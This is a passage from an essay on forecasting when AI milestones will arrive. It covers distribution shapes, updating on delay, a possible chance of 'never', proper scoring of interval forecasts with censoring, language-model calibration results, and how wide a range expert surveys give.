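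Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied both kinds of error in the cost histories of 53 technologies. They repeatedly picked a past date, estimated a trend from the few years before it and forecast the years after it. In their basic model, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from random yearly shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. The two terms are equal when τ equals m, so with the five years of data they mostly used, the trend error was larger on forecasts of more than five years. The real errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicted, once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the tendency of shocks in neighbouring years to go the same way.

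In their data, transistor costs fell by an average of 0.50 a year in natural logarithms, or about 39%, with yearly noise of 0.24. The table uses those numbers to calculate how long costs take to reach a target, and gives the early and late cases as multiples of the median.

| Median wait | Known trend, yearly noise | Trend estimated from five years of data, no further noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.55 to 1.83 | 0.78 to 1.38 |
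| 4 years | 0.74 to 1.36 | 0.78 to 1.38 |
| 16 years | 0.86 to 1.17 | 0.78 to 1.38 |

Fixed multiples make more sense when the main uncertainty is the rate of progress than when it is random variation along the way. For short forecasts on a well-measured trend, the multiples should move closer to 1 as the horizon gets longer. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster were also noisier, roughly in proportion, so a fast trend doesn't guarantee a narrow band.

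All of these bands are far narrower than the clinical one. Transistor costs followed an unusually steady trend and had an unambiguous unit, which is true of few AI milestones.

### When time passes and nothing arrives

Each month without the milestone is evidence, and the original forecast determines how to update on it. The forecaster deletes the part of the curve covering dates that have passed and rescales the rest to 100%. Caves derives this procedure from Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, but remarks that anyone could have written it down without the theorem.

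The shapes respond very differently. The table starts with a four-year median and shows the median remaining wait if the milestone still hasn't arrived.

| Years without arrival | Exponential | Weibull, k = 1.5 | Log-normal | Log-logistic | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 12 |

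As time passes without the milestone arriving, the remaining wait stays at four years under the exponential and shrinks steadily under the Weibull. Under the log-normal and log-logistic, the hazard rises to a peak and then falls, so the remaining wait shrinks at first and then grows. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, the hazard was already falling for most of the lifetimes observed, so the longer a fact had survived, the less likely it was to be replaced soon.

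The row for four years implies that, under the clinical rule, if a four-year median passes without the milestone, the new median is another four years away. This is because the rule puts the 75% point at double the median, and any forecast that does so has half of its remaining probability between the median and that point. A forecaster who moves the median from 2030 to 2034 when 2030 passes is therefore updating correctly under the rule if nothing else has been learned, even though the change may look evasive.

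The multiples change, though. After four years of waiting, the log-normal's early case is about half a year away and its late case nearly 18 years away, or 0.14 and 4.4 times the new median. Applying multiples of a quarter and three to the new median would give a narrower band than the original forecast implies. That band would be a new forecast and would need new evidence to support it.

Forecasters usually have fresh evidence beyond the fact that the milestone hasn't arrived. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. The project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty might grow if the milestone began to look further off, because it would spread over more years in the right tail. In a threshold model, the forecaster can also measure progress toward the threshold. If five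 of the ten doublings happen in the first 18 months, the milestone isn't late, and the fact that it hasn't arrived adds almost no information.

Gott's rule uses none of this evidence. Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He assumed his visit came at a random point in the Wall's lifetime, which implied a 50% chance that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, the rule gives a median of another 70 years until human-level AI, with a 10% chance of arrival in the next eight. Counting from the deep learning boom of 2012 gives a median of 14 years, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the starting dates.

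Caves thinks the argument is wrong as a universal method. If an atom has a known, constant chance of decaying, its age doesn't affect how much longer it will last, yet the rule predicts from age alone. The rule also gives a woman on her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. A later paper, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), finds both of the usual derivations flawed and concludes that "nothing licenses indiscriminate use" of the rule.

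If the hazard is constant and a forecaster considers every possible value of it equally likely before the wait begins, updating on the wait so far does give Gott's formula exactly. Few people know that little about AI, so Gott's row in the table of multiples is best read as an outer limit, the band for someone who knows only how long the wait has been.

Under Lindy's law, a milder version of the same idea, the expected remaining life of something like a technology is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, shows that this implies a power law, a curve whose tail shrinks by a fixed factor each time the duration doubles. The late tail of the log-logistic behaves this way, and after a very long wait the median remaining time settles at about 55% of the time already elapsed.

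### A chance of never

Every distribution in the table of multiples eventually approaches 100%. A forecaster who thinks the milestone may never arrive can scale the curve down. If the chance that it never arrives is n, the probability of arrival by any date is (1 − n) times what it would be if arrival were certain. The late case is the date when the scaled curve reaches 90%, so it is infinite if n is 10% or more. The 75% point also becomes infinite when n reaches 25%, and the median when n reaches 50%.

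The late case moves a long way before that happens. This table starts with the log-normal and a four-year median.

| Chance of never | Early case | Median | Late case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 years | 4.0 years | 15 years |
| 5% | 1.1 years | 4.3 years | 21 years |
| 9% | 1.1 years | 4.5 years | 42 years |
| 10% | 1.1 years | 4.6 years | none |

A small chance that the milestone never happens has little effect on the early case but can make the late case much later. Kokotajlo's median wait is four years, and he gives a 10% chance of a wait beyond 25 years, which puts his late multiple above six. The log-normal in the table would need about a 7% chance of never to match that. A distribution with a tail that falls more slowly could match it with no chance of never, and his published 10%, 50% and 90% points aren't enough to distinguish the two.

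The milestone may also never arrive because something outside the technology, such as a catastrophe or a permanent ban, stops AI development for good. Suppose the hazard of such a stop is a constant 2% a year, and the milestone has a constant hazard of about 17.3% a year, which on its own would give a four-year median. The chance that the stop comes first is 2 divided by 19.3, or just over 10%, which is enough to make the late case infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic's model-based forecasts exclude this possibility because they assume no large-scale catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown.

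The probability that the milestone never arrives also grows with the wait. If a forecaster starts with a 5% chance of never and the median passes without the milestone, half of the original probability is ruled out, but none of the "never" part is. That 5% is now 10% of what remains, and the new late case is infinite. A forecast that began with a late case of 21 years can therefore have no finite late case once its median has passed, even if the forecaster changes no assumptions.

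In that case, it is better to replace the late multiple with probabilities by date. Smith-Uffen and colleagues similarly suggest quoting the percentage of melanoma patients on immunotherapy who are still alive after one, two and five years. For AI, the forecast would give the chance that the milestone arrives within one, five and twenty years, with the remaining probability covering both "later" and "never".

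## How to score a range when some milestones have not arrived

The cancer researchers tested their multiples mostly by coverage, which is a poor test on its own. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can get 80% coverage by giving eight out of ten milestones ranges that span centuries and the other two ranges of a few hours.

Coverage also treats all misses alike, so a milestone that arrives a week before its early case counts the same as one that arrives five years before it. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares two models that forecast flu in the United States one week ahead. Their 80% ranges were about equally wide, but the first model's contained 88% of outcomes and the second's contained all of them. The second model scored better because it missed less, although the first looks closer to calibrated when judged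 by coverage.

### Proper scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which here is a penalty, so lower is better. A rule is proper if forecasters can't lower their expected penalty by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report raises their expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) argue in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Properness alone isn't enough, because a rule that gives every forecast a penalty of 42 is technically proper, as Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*

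In the table below, y is the actual arrival time and F(t) is the stated chance of arrival by time t. The density f is the stated probability per unit of time, q is the time by which the forecast gives probability τ of arrival, and m is the median. A range runs from l to u and leaves out probability α, half at each end.

| Score | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Quantile (pinball) loss | τ × (y − q) if y is after q; (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is before q |
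| Interval score | (u − l), plus (2/α) × (l − y) if y is before l, or (2/α) × (y − u) if y is after u |
| Weighted interval score, for K ranges | [½ × the distance from m to y, plus (α/2) × the interval score of each range] ÷ (K + ½) |
| Brier score at time t | (1 − F(t))² if the milestone has arrived by t; F(t)² if it hasn't |
| Continuous ranked probability score | the Brier score integrated over all times t |
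| Logarithmic score | −ln f(y) |

The pinball loss scores a single point on the curve. For the late case, τ is 0.9, so the loss is 0.9 for each year the milestone arrives after the late-case date and 0.1 for each year it arrives before. Moving that date one day later lowers the loss by 0.9 of a day if the milestone arrives after the new date and raises it by 0.1 of a day if it arrives earlier. The expected decrease and increase balance when the chance of a later arrival is 10%, which is how the late case is defined. The same argument works for any other point, so the loss is proper.

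For an 80% range, α is 0.2, and the interval score is the width plus ten times the distance of any miss. Extending the range by a year adds one point to the score and removes ten if the milestone arrives beyond the new end, so it is worth doing only while the chance of that is above 10%. Bracher and colleagues show that the interval score is the rescaled sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, so it is proper because those losses are.

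This works because 10% of the probability falls before the early case and 10% after the late case. Some forecasters might prefer to give the shortest range that contains 80% of the probability. On a lopsided curve, that range would start before the early case and end well before the late case. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) proves that, in practically relevant settings, no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best strategy for such a range.

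The weighted interval score combines the median with several ranges. The clinical rule gives a 50% range and an 80% range. Its score is the sum of half the median's error, a quarter of the 50% range's interval score, and a tenth of the 80% range's interval score, all divided by 2.5. Epidemiologists use a version with 11 ranges for COVID-19. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the score the de facto standard in their field. Epidemiologists also still use the 80% interval score, as in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

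As the number of ranges grows, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole forecast curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the day of arrival. The continuous ranked probability score is proper because the Brier score is proper at every date. If a forecaster believes the chance of arrival by some date is p but reports r, the expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when r equals p. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) derive the same result for survival forecasts in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*.

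The logarithmic score depends only on the forecast's density at the date when the milestone arrived. It is proper, meaning that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a yes on a yes-or-no question is p but reports r. Raising r slightly lowers the expected penalty from a yes by p/r per unit of increase and raises the expected penalty from a no by (1 − p)/(1 − r). These effects are equal only when r equals p, and the argument extends to a forecast with many possible dates. The penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave no probability to what happened. The organisers of a US flu forecasting contest capped the penalty for that reason, but Bracher and colleagues note that the capped score is no longer proper.

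The logarithmic and interval-based scores can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is a surprise. Bracher and colleagues compared a forecast centred near 60 with a narrower one centred near 80, for an outcome of 190. The wider forecast did better on the logarithmic score because it gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The narrower one did better on the weighted interval score because its points were closer to 190. It scored 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*). If being surprised even once would do serious harm, the logarithmic score is the better choice.

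### Years or ratios

When ranges are scored in years, one bad miss on a thirty-year forecast can outweigh a dozen short forecasts. Multiplicative bands need a score based on ratios. The easiest way to get one is to apply the usual formula to the logarithms of the arrival time and of every point in the forecast. The width becomes ln(u/l), which is ln 12, or 2.48, for any band from a quarter to three times the median. A miss becomes the logarithm of the factor by which the arrival time fell outside the range.

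The score stays proper because taking logarithms keeps dates in the same order. The 10% point of the arrival time becomes the 10% point of its logarithm, so the forecaster still answers the same question, on a different scale. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* for epidemics, where growth is also roughly exponential. When they rescored seven models' COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations, the ranking changed, although the same model stayed first.

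Suppose two forecasters both give a milestone a median of 10 years. One uses the clinical multiples to get an 80% range of 2.5 to 30 years, and the other uses a range of 5 to 20 years.

| Arrival | Wide range, log scale | Narrow range, log scale | Wide range, in years | Narrow range, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.48 | 3.62 | 27.5 | 25 |
| 6 years | 2.48 | 1.39 | 27.5 | 15 |
| 25 years | 2.48 | 3.62 | 27.5 | 65 |

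On the log scale, the narrow range has a 1.10-point advantage before any penalty for a miss, and it scores better if the milestone arrives between about 4.5 and 22 years. Arrival at 4 years falls outside the narrow range by a factor of 1.25. The penalty is 10 × ln 1.25, or 2.23, which is larger than the advantage, so the wide range scores better. When scored in years, the same miss is only one year, and the narrow range still scores better. Arrival at 25 years also misses by a factor of 1.25 and gets the same penalty on the log scale, but in years its penalty is five times that of the early miss.

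The scale therefore has to be chosen before the outcomes are known. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) warns that changing the scale can also change which of two forecasts gets the better continuous ranked probability score. The logarithmic score does not have this problem, because the difference between two forecasts' scores is the same on any scale.

An average score over many arrivals can show which forecaster is better, but a single arrival can't. If arrival times follow a log-normal with quartiles at 5 and 20 years, the average score on the log scale is about 3.7 for the wide range and 4.5 for the narrow one. If 5 and 20 years are the true 10% and 90% points of a log-normal, the average is 2.5 for the wide range and 1.9 for the narrow one.

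The forecast and the outcome have to be converted to logarithms before scoring. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of finished scores is improper, and in their simulation it favoured overconfident models. They also caution against dividing a score in years by something taken from the forecast itself, such as its mean. For example, suppose the score is the error of the reported median divided by that median, so lower is better. If the true distribution is log-normal with quartiles at half and double its median, a forecaster who reports the true median scores 1.18 on average, while one who reports a million years gets a better average score of almost exactly 1.

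Very early arrivals receive extreme penalties because the logarithm of a time approaches minus infinity as the time approaches zero. With an early case of one year, the penalty is 10 × ln 365, or 59, for arrival the day after the forecast, and about 40 for arrival a week after it. Few people would want six days to change the score that much. Adding a constant, such as one month, to every time before taking logarithms fixes this. By Bosse and colleagues' rule of thumb, the constant makes little difference to times more than five times its length.

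### Language models' 90% ranges

In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) used a log-scale interval score to grade language models' forecasts. They generated 1,000 questions with numerical answers from news published between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage in millions of ounces. They tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main test, each model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90% range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the score multiplies the size of a miss by 20, and missing by a factor of two adds a penalty of almost 14 points.

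No model's ranges contained 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, and the worst model reached 61.5%. If the errors were log-normal and centred on the right answer, Gemini's ranges would have needed to be about 1.3 times as wide on the log scale to contain 90%. For example, a range of 0.5 to 2 times a central value would have become roughly 0.4 to 2.5 times that value.

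Some models ranked differently on coverage than on interval score. GPT-5.1 covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4 but had a clearly better interval score because it placed its ranges more efficiently. Most models also did worse on large numbers, covering more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

When the prompt didn't specify a probability, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and its average score worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. Asking for "a plausible range" for an AI milestone is likely to cause a similar problem, at least with a language model.

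Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and companies have since released stronger models, which may score above 79.1%. Unlike questions about AI timelines, these questions all had known answers by the time of grading, and nearly all concerned quantities rather than waiting times.

### Why dropping late milestones fails

Scoring only the milestones that have arrived makes even a perfect forecaster's predictions look too late, and this bias shrinks only gradually as more time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a median of four years, and the clinical rule is exactly right. After four years, 50 have arrived, and 20% of those came before their early case instead of 10%. After eight years, 75 have arrived. Of those, 13% came before the early case, two-thirds came before the median, and none came after the late case.

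Forecasters who expect this kind of grading also have a reason to misreport. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that if only some outcomes count, forecasters score best by reporting their true curve restricted to those outcomes. If the grading takes place after four years, they should report only the part of the curve before year four. Half of that part lies before year two, so a forecaster whose true median is four years scores best by reporting a median of two years.

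Lerch and colleagues simulated the effect with a forecaster who had the best available information and an "extremist" who used the same information but always predicted values that were far too high. Over all outcomes, the good forecaster had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05, where lower is better. Over just the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. People who judge AI forecasts only after a famous milestone is reached make the same kind of selection, with early arrival as the extreme outcome, so they can favor forecasters who always predict dates that are too early.

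Evaluators can still divide milestones into groups if they do it by forecast rather than by outcome, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends. For example, it is fair to group all milestones with a median under three years, but unfair to group all milestones that have arrived.

Methods meant to remove the bias can still leave it in place. Kvamme and Borgan tried to predict when customers would leave a music streaming service, using data that stopped in January 2017. One model dropped customers whose records ended too soon, so it overestimated how likely customers were to leave. At long time spans, a standard score still rated this model better than a sounder one, even though the score reweights the remaining customers to make up for the missing ones. Kvamme and Borgan traced the problem to the reweighting, which can fail when every customer's cut-off date is predictable.

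### Two scores that use every milestone

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes a general remedy. The evaluator cuts off the forecast at the date of the last check, puts all the probability after that date into one outcome, "not yet", and applies a proper score to the result.

With the logarithmic score, where lower is better, a milestone that has arrived gets −ln f(y), and one that hasn't arrived by the cut-off c gets −ln(1 − F(c)). For example, the two earlier log-normal forecasts both have ten-year medians. If the milestone hasn't arrived by year 20, the wide forecast scores 1.39 because its probability of that was 25%, while the narrow one scores 2.30 because its probability was 10%. If the milestone arrived at exactly ten years, the narrow forecast scores 0.64 lower than the wide one because its density there is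 1.9 times as high.

This score needs a density, which five points on a curve don't provide. A forecaster can specify a distribution that fits the points, or the evaluator can divide time into intervals and use the probability each forecast gave to the interval when the milestone arrived. The intervals must be the same for everyone. If each forecaster's early case, median and late case set the boundaries, a forecast too wide to be useful would get the same penalties as a narrow one whenever outcomes fell in the corresponding intervals.

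An evaluator using Brier scores picks a few dates in advance and needs only the forecast's probabilities at those dates. Suppose the dates are one, two, four and eight years after the forecast, and the forecaster applies the clinical rule to a four-year median.

| Years after the forecast | Stated chance of arrival | Penalty if arrival comes at 3 years | Penalty if nothing arrives by 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
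| 1 | 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 8 | 75% | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Total | | 0.3850 | 0.8850 |

The milestone that hasn't arrived still gets a score at every date, without anyone having to guess when it will arrive. When the dates are close together, the total approximates a continuous ranked probability score that stops at the last date. Lerch and colleagues show that a score restricted this way is still proper. Dates that keep doubling, like these, are evenly spaced in log time, so the total gives equal weight to equal ratios of time.

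Forecasts made in different years have different cut-offs. At the five-year date, Kvamme and Borgan's version of the Brier score would count only forecasts that are at least five years old. It leaves out a three-year-old forecast even if its milestone has already arrived, because the other milestones in the same batch are still pending and counting only the ones that arrived early would bring the bias back.

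Filling in the missing arrival dates from the forecaster's own curve can distort the score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) extended four standard scores to censored data, but its proofs that they are proper require weights from the true distribution, which nobody knows. Jonkers and colleagues tested taking those weights from the forecast being scored. In one of four simulated settings, the resulting Brier score ranked the true distribution last out of five forecasts. Scores whose treatment of censoring didn't depend on the forecast ranked it first every time.

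Zobolas and colleagues find that a reweighted Brier score and the censored logarithmic score can both become improper when the study ends before everyone has had the event. In their simulations, the logarithmic score still separated good models from bad ones. They recommend at least 50 to 100 cases. Few sets of AI forecasts are that large, and milestones that fall in the same burst of progress don't count as separate cases.

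A cut-off at a check date agreed in advance causes no bias. But if a benchmark's owners stop testing new models because progress has stalled, the cut-off itself is evidence that the milestone will arrive late, and neither score accounts for that.

### The late case beyond the cut-off

Neither score can test the part of a forecast beyond the last check. Suppose two forecasters give the same probabilities up to year eight, including a 75% chance of arrival by then. One puts the late case at 12 years, and the other assigns the remaining 25% to "never". At year eight their scores are the same, whatever has happened. Jonkers and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where estimating five-year risk from two years of follow-up requires extrapolation.

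An evaluator can test the late multiple of three directly only after three times the median forecast time has passed. For forecasts made in December 2026, that is December 2038 if the median is four years and mid-2028 if it is six months. The first good evidence about late cases will therefore come from short forecasts, and it may not apply to long ones because the relative width of a range can change with the horizon.

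An earlier check still gives partial evidence. Under the clinical rule, 25 of 100 milestones should be outstanding at twice the median, and 15 of those should arrive before three times the median. If 45 are outstanding, 35 of them would have to arrive in that period for the late case to hold. That is 78% of those outstanding, compared with the expected 60%, so the late case is probably too early. If exactly 25 are outstanding, the forecast was right at twice the median, but the correct late case could still be three times the median, far later or never.

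## How wide a range experts give when asked

Anyone can check whether AI forecasters' own ranges resemble the clinical ones, even though it is too early to score the late end of a recent forecast. Dividing a forecaster's early and late cases by their median gives the multiples to compare, as long as all three times are measured from the day of the forecast.

### Stated ranges as multiples of the median

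In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some forecast when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation (full automation of labour). Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers, whose medians were 5, 20 and 50 years for tasks, and 40, 70 and 100 years for occupations.

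The table also includes forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made in April and May 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts date from December 2025 and come mainly from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Ord's comes from his Forethought essay.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median wait | 10% | 25% | 75% | 90% |
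|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical rule | | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2023 survey | Machines better at every task | 20 years | 0.25 | | | 2.5 |
| 2023 survey | Machines better in every occupation | 70 years | 0.57 | | | 1.4 |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that general AI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 24 years | | 0.54 | 1.6 | |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts | 5 years | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | about 5 |
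| Lifland | Automated coder | 6.5 years | 0.23 | | | 9 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | 12 years | 0.25 | | | 8 |

The early multiples are similar, with all but the occupation question falling between a fifth and a quarter of the median. Ord's one-in-five chance of arrival within five years also fits, since the clinical rule reaches 20% at about 0.4 times the median, or about five years for his median of 12 years.

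The late multiples range from 1.4 to 9. The survey's answers about tasks are slightly tighter than the clinical rule, while the forecasts from the three people who have published detailed ones all have much longer tails. Applied to Lifland's median, the clinical rule would put the late case in 2045, whereas his own late case is 2085.

Kokotajlo's late multiple is approximate because accounts of his view differ. In the AI Futures Project's December post, he gave a 6% chance of no general AI by 2050, which puts his late case before that year. Ord reads Kokotajlo's chart as putting it after 2050. Either way, the late case is about 25 years away. The median date was December 2030, five years after Kokotajlo made the forecast, but Ord counts it as four years, which makes the multiple larger than six. Ord also splits the same forecast by US presidential term, giving a 28% chance of arrival by January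 2029 and 76% by January 2037. Those figures imply a typical range close to the clinical half and double.

Lifland deliberately lengthened the late tail of his forecast. With his parameters, the project's model put the median in late 2030 and the 90% point in 2062, already more than seven times as far away. He moved the median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and moved the 90% point to 2085. Brendan Halstead, who joined the project's forecasts in August 2026, made a similar correction. According to the AI Futures Project, his result from the model was a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

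A small chance of "never" could explain tails like these. In the earlier log-normal example, a 5% chance of "never" gives a late multiple of about 5, like Kokotajlo's, and a 9% chance gives about 9, like Lifland's. Neither forecaster described his tail that way.

LEAP's range looks narrow partly because the panelists forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. That year is only 3.1 times as far away as their median of 2050, so the range excludes any longer wait. The arrival date is the year in which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

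The median expert gave an 80% chance that the agreement would come before 2100. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. The 90% point comes after 2100 or never. This correction is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

The occupation answers are evenly spaced, at 40, 70 and 100 years, as if respondents had added and subtracted 30 years instead of multiplying. But each figure is a median across people, and the median respondent on the 10% question may not be the median respondent on the 90% question. The ranges are somewhat wider at other percentiles. The 15th-percentile answers were 10, 20 and 35 years, a late multiple of 1.75, and the 85th-percentile answers were 100, 200 and 500 years, a late multiple of 2.5. Even the widest of these ranges is narrower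 than the clinical rule's.

### How much the wording matters

The other half of the respondents were given fixed years instead of fixed probabilities, and stated how likely the milestone was by each one. For tasks, their median answers were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Respondents given fixed probabilities put the 10% point at 5 years and the median at 20. Asking about fixed years therefore doubled both times and left the early multiple at 0.25. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting curves to the answers, with medians of 34 years for fixed years and 17 for fixed probabilities.

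The pattern also appeared in 2016 and 2022, and it holds for specific jobs. Among people who were given years and asked for probabilities, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043. Among those who were given probabilities and asked for years, only about 15% named 2043 or later for a 50% chance.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. With both styles of question combined, the survey's median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, or 24 and 93 years away. These should be nearly the same event, because a machine that can do every task can do every job made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the occupation question had first forecast when four specific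 jobs would be automated, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have led them to give later dates.

In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they entered it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years.

These effects are large compared with the clinical band. A doubling is as large as the band's distance from the median to the 75% point. The fourfold gap between tasks and occupations is larger than the threefold distance from the median to the late case. A clinical band around the 24-year median for tasks would therefore end at 72 years, two decades before the median for occupations.

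Suppose 34 years is the right median for tasks and the clinical shape is exactly right. A forecaster who answered the fixed-probability version would draw a band around 17 years and put the late case at 51. The chance of a later arrival would be about 35%, when it should be 10%. The multiples would have failed only because of the question's wording.

The wording of the question can move the median more than news does. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the median wait for tasks fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24. Asking experts for the year when a given probability is reached, rather than the probability by a given year, cuts the wait by half.

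Readers mostly see the earlier of the two headline dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and the seventh also gave the later one, for occupations.

### Fitting curves to three answers

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers, minimising the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. They then averaged the fitted probabilities across respondents for each year. Adamczewski tested how much each of these choices affects the result.

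A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through any two answers but usually not all three. In the worst fits, the curve matches the median and either the 10% or the 90% point but misses the other, so the errors affect the early or late case. One respondent thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a later arrival from one in ten to one in 5,000.

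Squared error causes this because it penalizes equal gaps in probability equally. Fitting 99.98% to a stated 90% adds about 0.01 to the error, the same as fitting 60% to a stated 50%. Adamczewski recommends the logarithmic loss, −Σ[p ln p̂ + (1 − p) ln(1 − p̂)], where p is the stated probability and p̂ the fitted one. Compared with a perfect fit, the miss at 90% increases this loss about 26 times as much as the miss at 50%. His plots suggest that squared error gives extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the data, while the logarithmic loss avoids the extreme misses.

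Adamczewski then fitted Weibull and generalised gamma curves with both kinds of loss. He also tried "flexible" curves of his own design, which interpolate smoothly between the three answers and match them exactly. The combined forecast hardly changed in any version. He found this somewhat surprising, given the bad individual fits, and suggests that most of the gamma curves fit well enough that the rest didn't matter.

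The choice of distribution family mattered much more in the earlier comparison, where the exponential put the early case at 0.15 times the median and the log-normal put it at 0.27 times. Those curves shared only a median, so the other points depended on the family. Survey respondents give the 10%, 50% and 90% points themselves, so a curve fitted to their answers can vary little between those points. The choice of family becomes important again beyond the 90% point, where there are no answers to fit.

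The data are numbers that respondents entered and include no actual arrival dates, so none of this is evidence about when milestones arrive. Respondents also never saw the curves, so they didn't endorse any family of curves.

The answers themselves are another reason for doubt. A Weibull with k at 1.34 fits the median answers for tasks almost perfectly, and k was close to that in the breast cancer trials. But fitting the answers for occupations takes a k of about 3.4, which means the hazard grows fivefold every time the elapsed time doubles. The task and occupation questions describe nearly the same event, so the answers wouldn't have such different shapes if they reflected how progress happens. The ratios probably depend more on which round numbers feel sensible for a 20-year wait and for a 70-year one.

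How the respondents' forecasts are combined matters far more than which family of curve is used. The table gives the years in which three combined forecasts reach 20%, 50% and 80%. It also gives the waits from 2023 to 20% and 80% as multiples of the median wait. The clinical rule puts these multiples at about 0.4 for 20% and 2.3 for 80%.

| Combined forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% | Multiples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
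| Tasks, average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 0.33 and 3.6 |
| Occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 0.32 and 9.4 |
| Both questions, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 0.5 and 1.6 |

The same survey can therefore support a band either narrower or much wider than the clinical one. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He is more confident that summaries should give two points on the curve, such as 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103, instead of a single year.

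### Uncertainty within people and disagreement between them

An average of many forecasts is wide both because each person is unsure and because people disagree. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of respondents put the probability of full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while another put it near 100%. An average of about 50% for such a year would match very few respondents' beliefs.

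The shaded band on the survey's published graph is a 95% confidence interval for the average, and it is narrow because thousands of people answered. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph. Even the middle half of respondents gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048.

The raw answers allow a rough comparison between each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement among respondents. For tasks, the typical respondent's 80% range was 5 to 50 years. If that range is log-normal, its standard deviation is 0.90 in natural logarithms. Respondents' medians ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 at the 85th, which implies a standard deviation of 0.95 between people, slightly larger than the individual uncertainty. For occupations, the figures are 0.36 within people and 1.11 between them, so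 the typical respondent was fairly confident of a date far from the dates many others gave.

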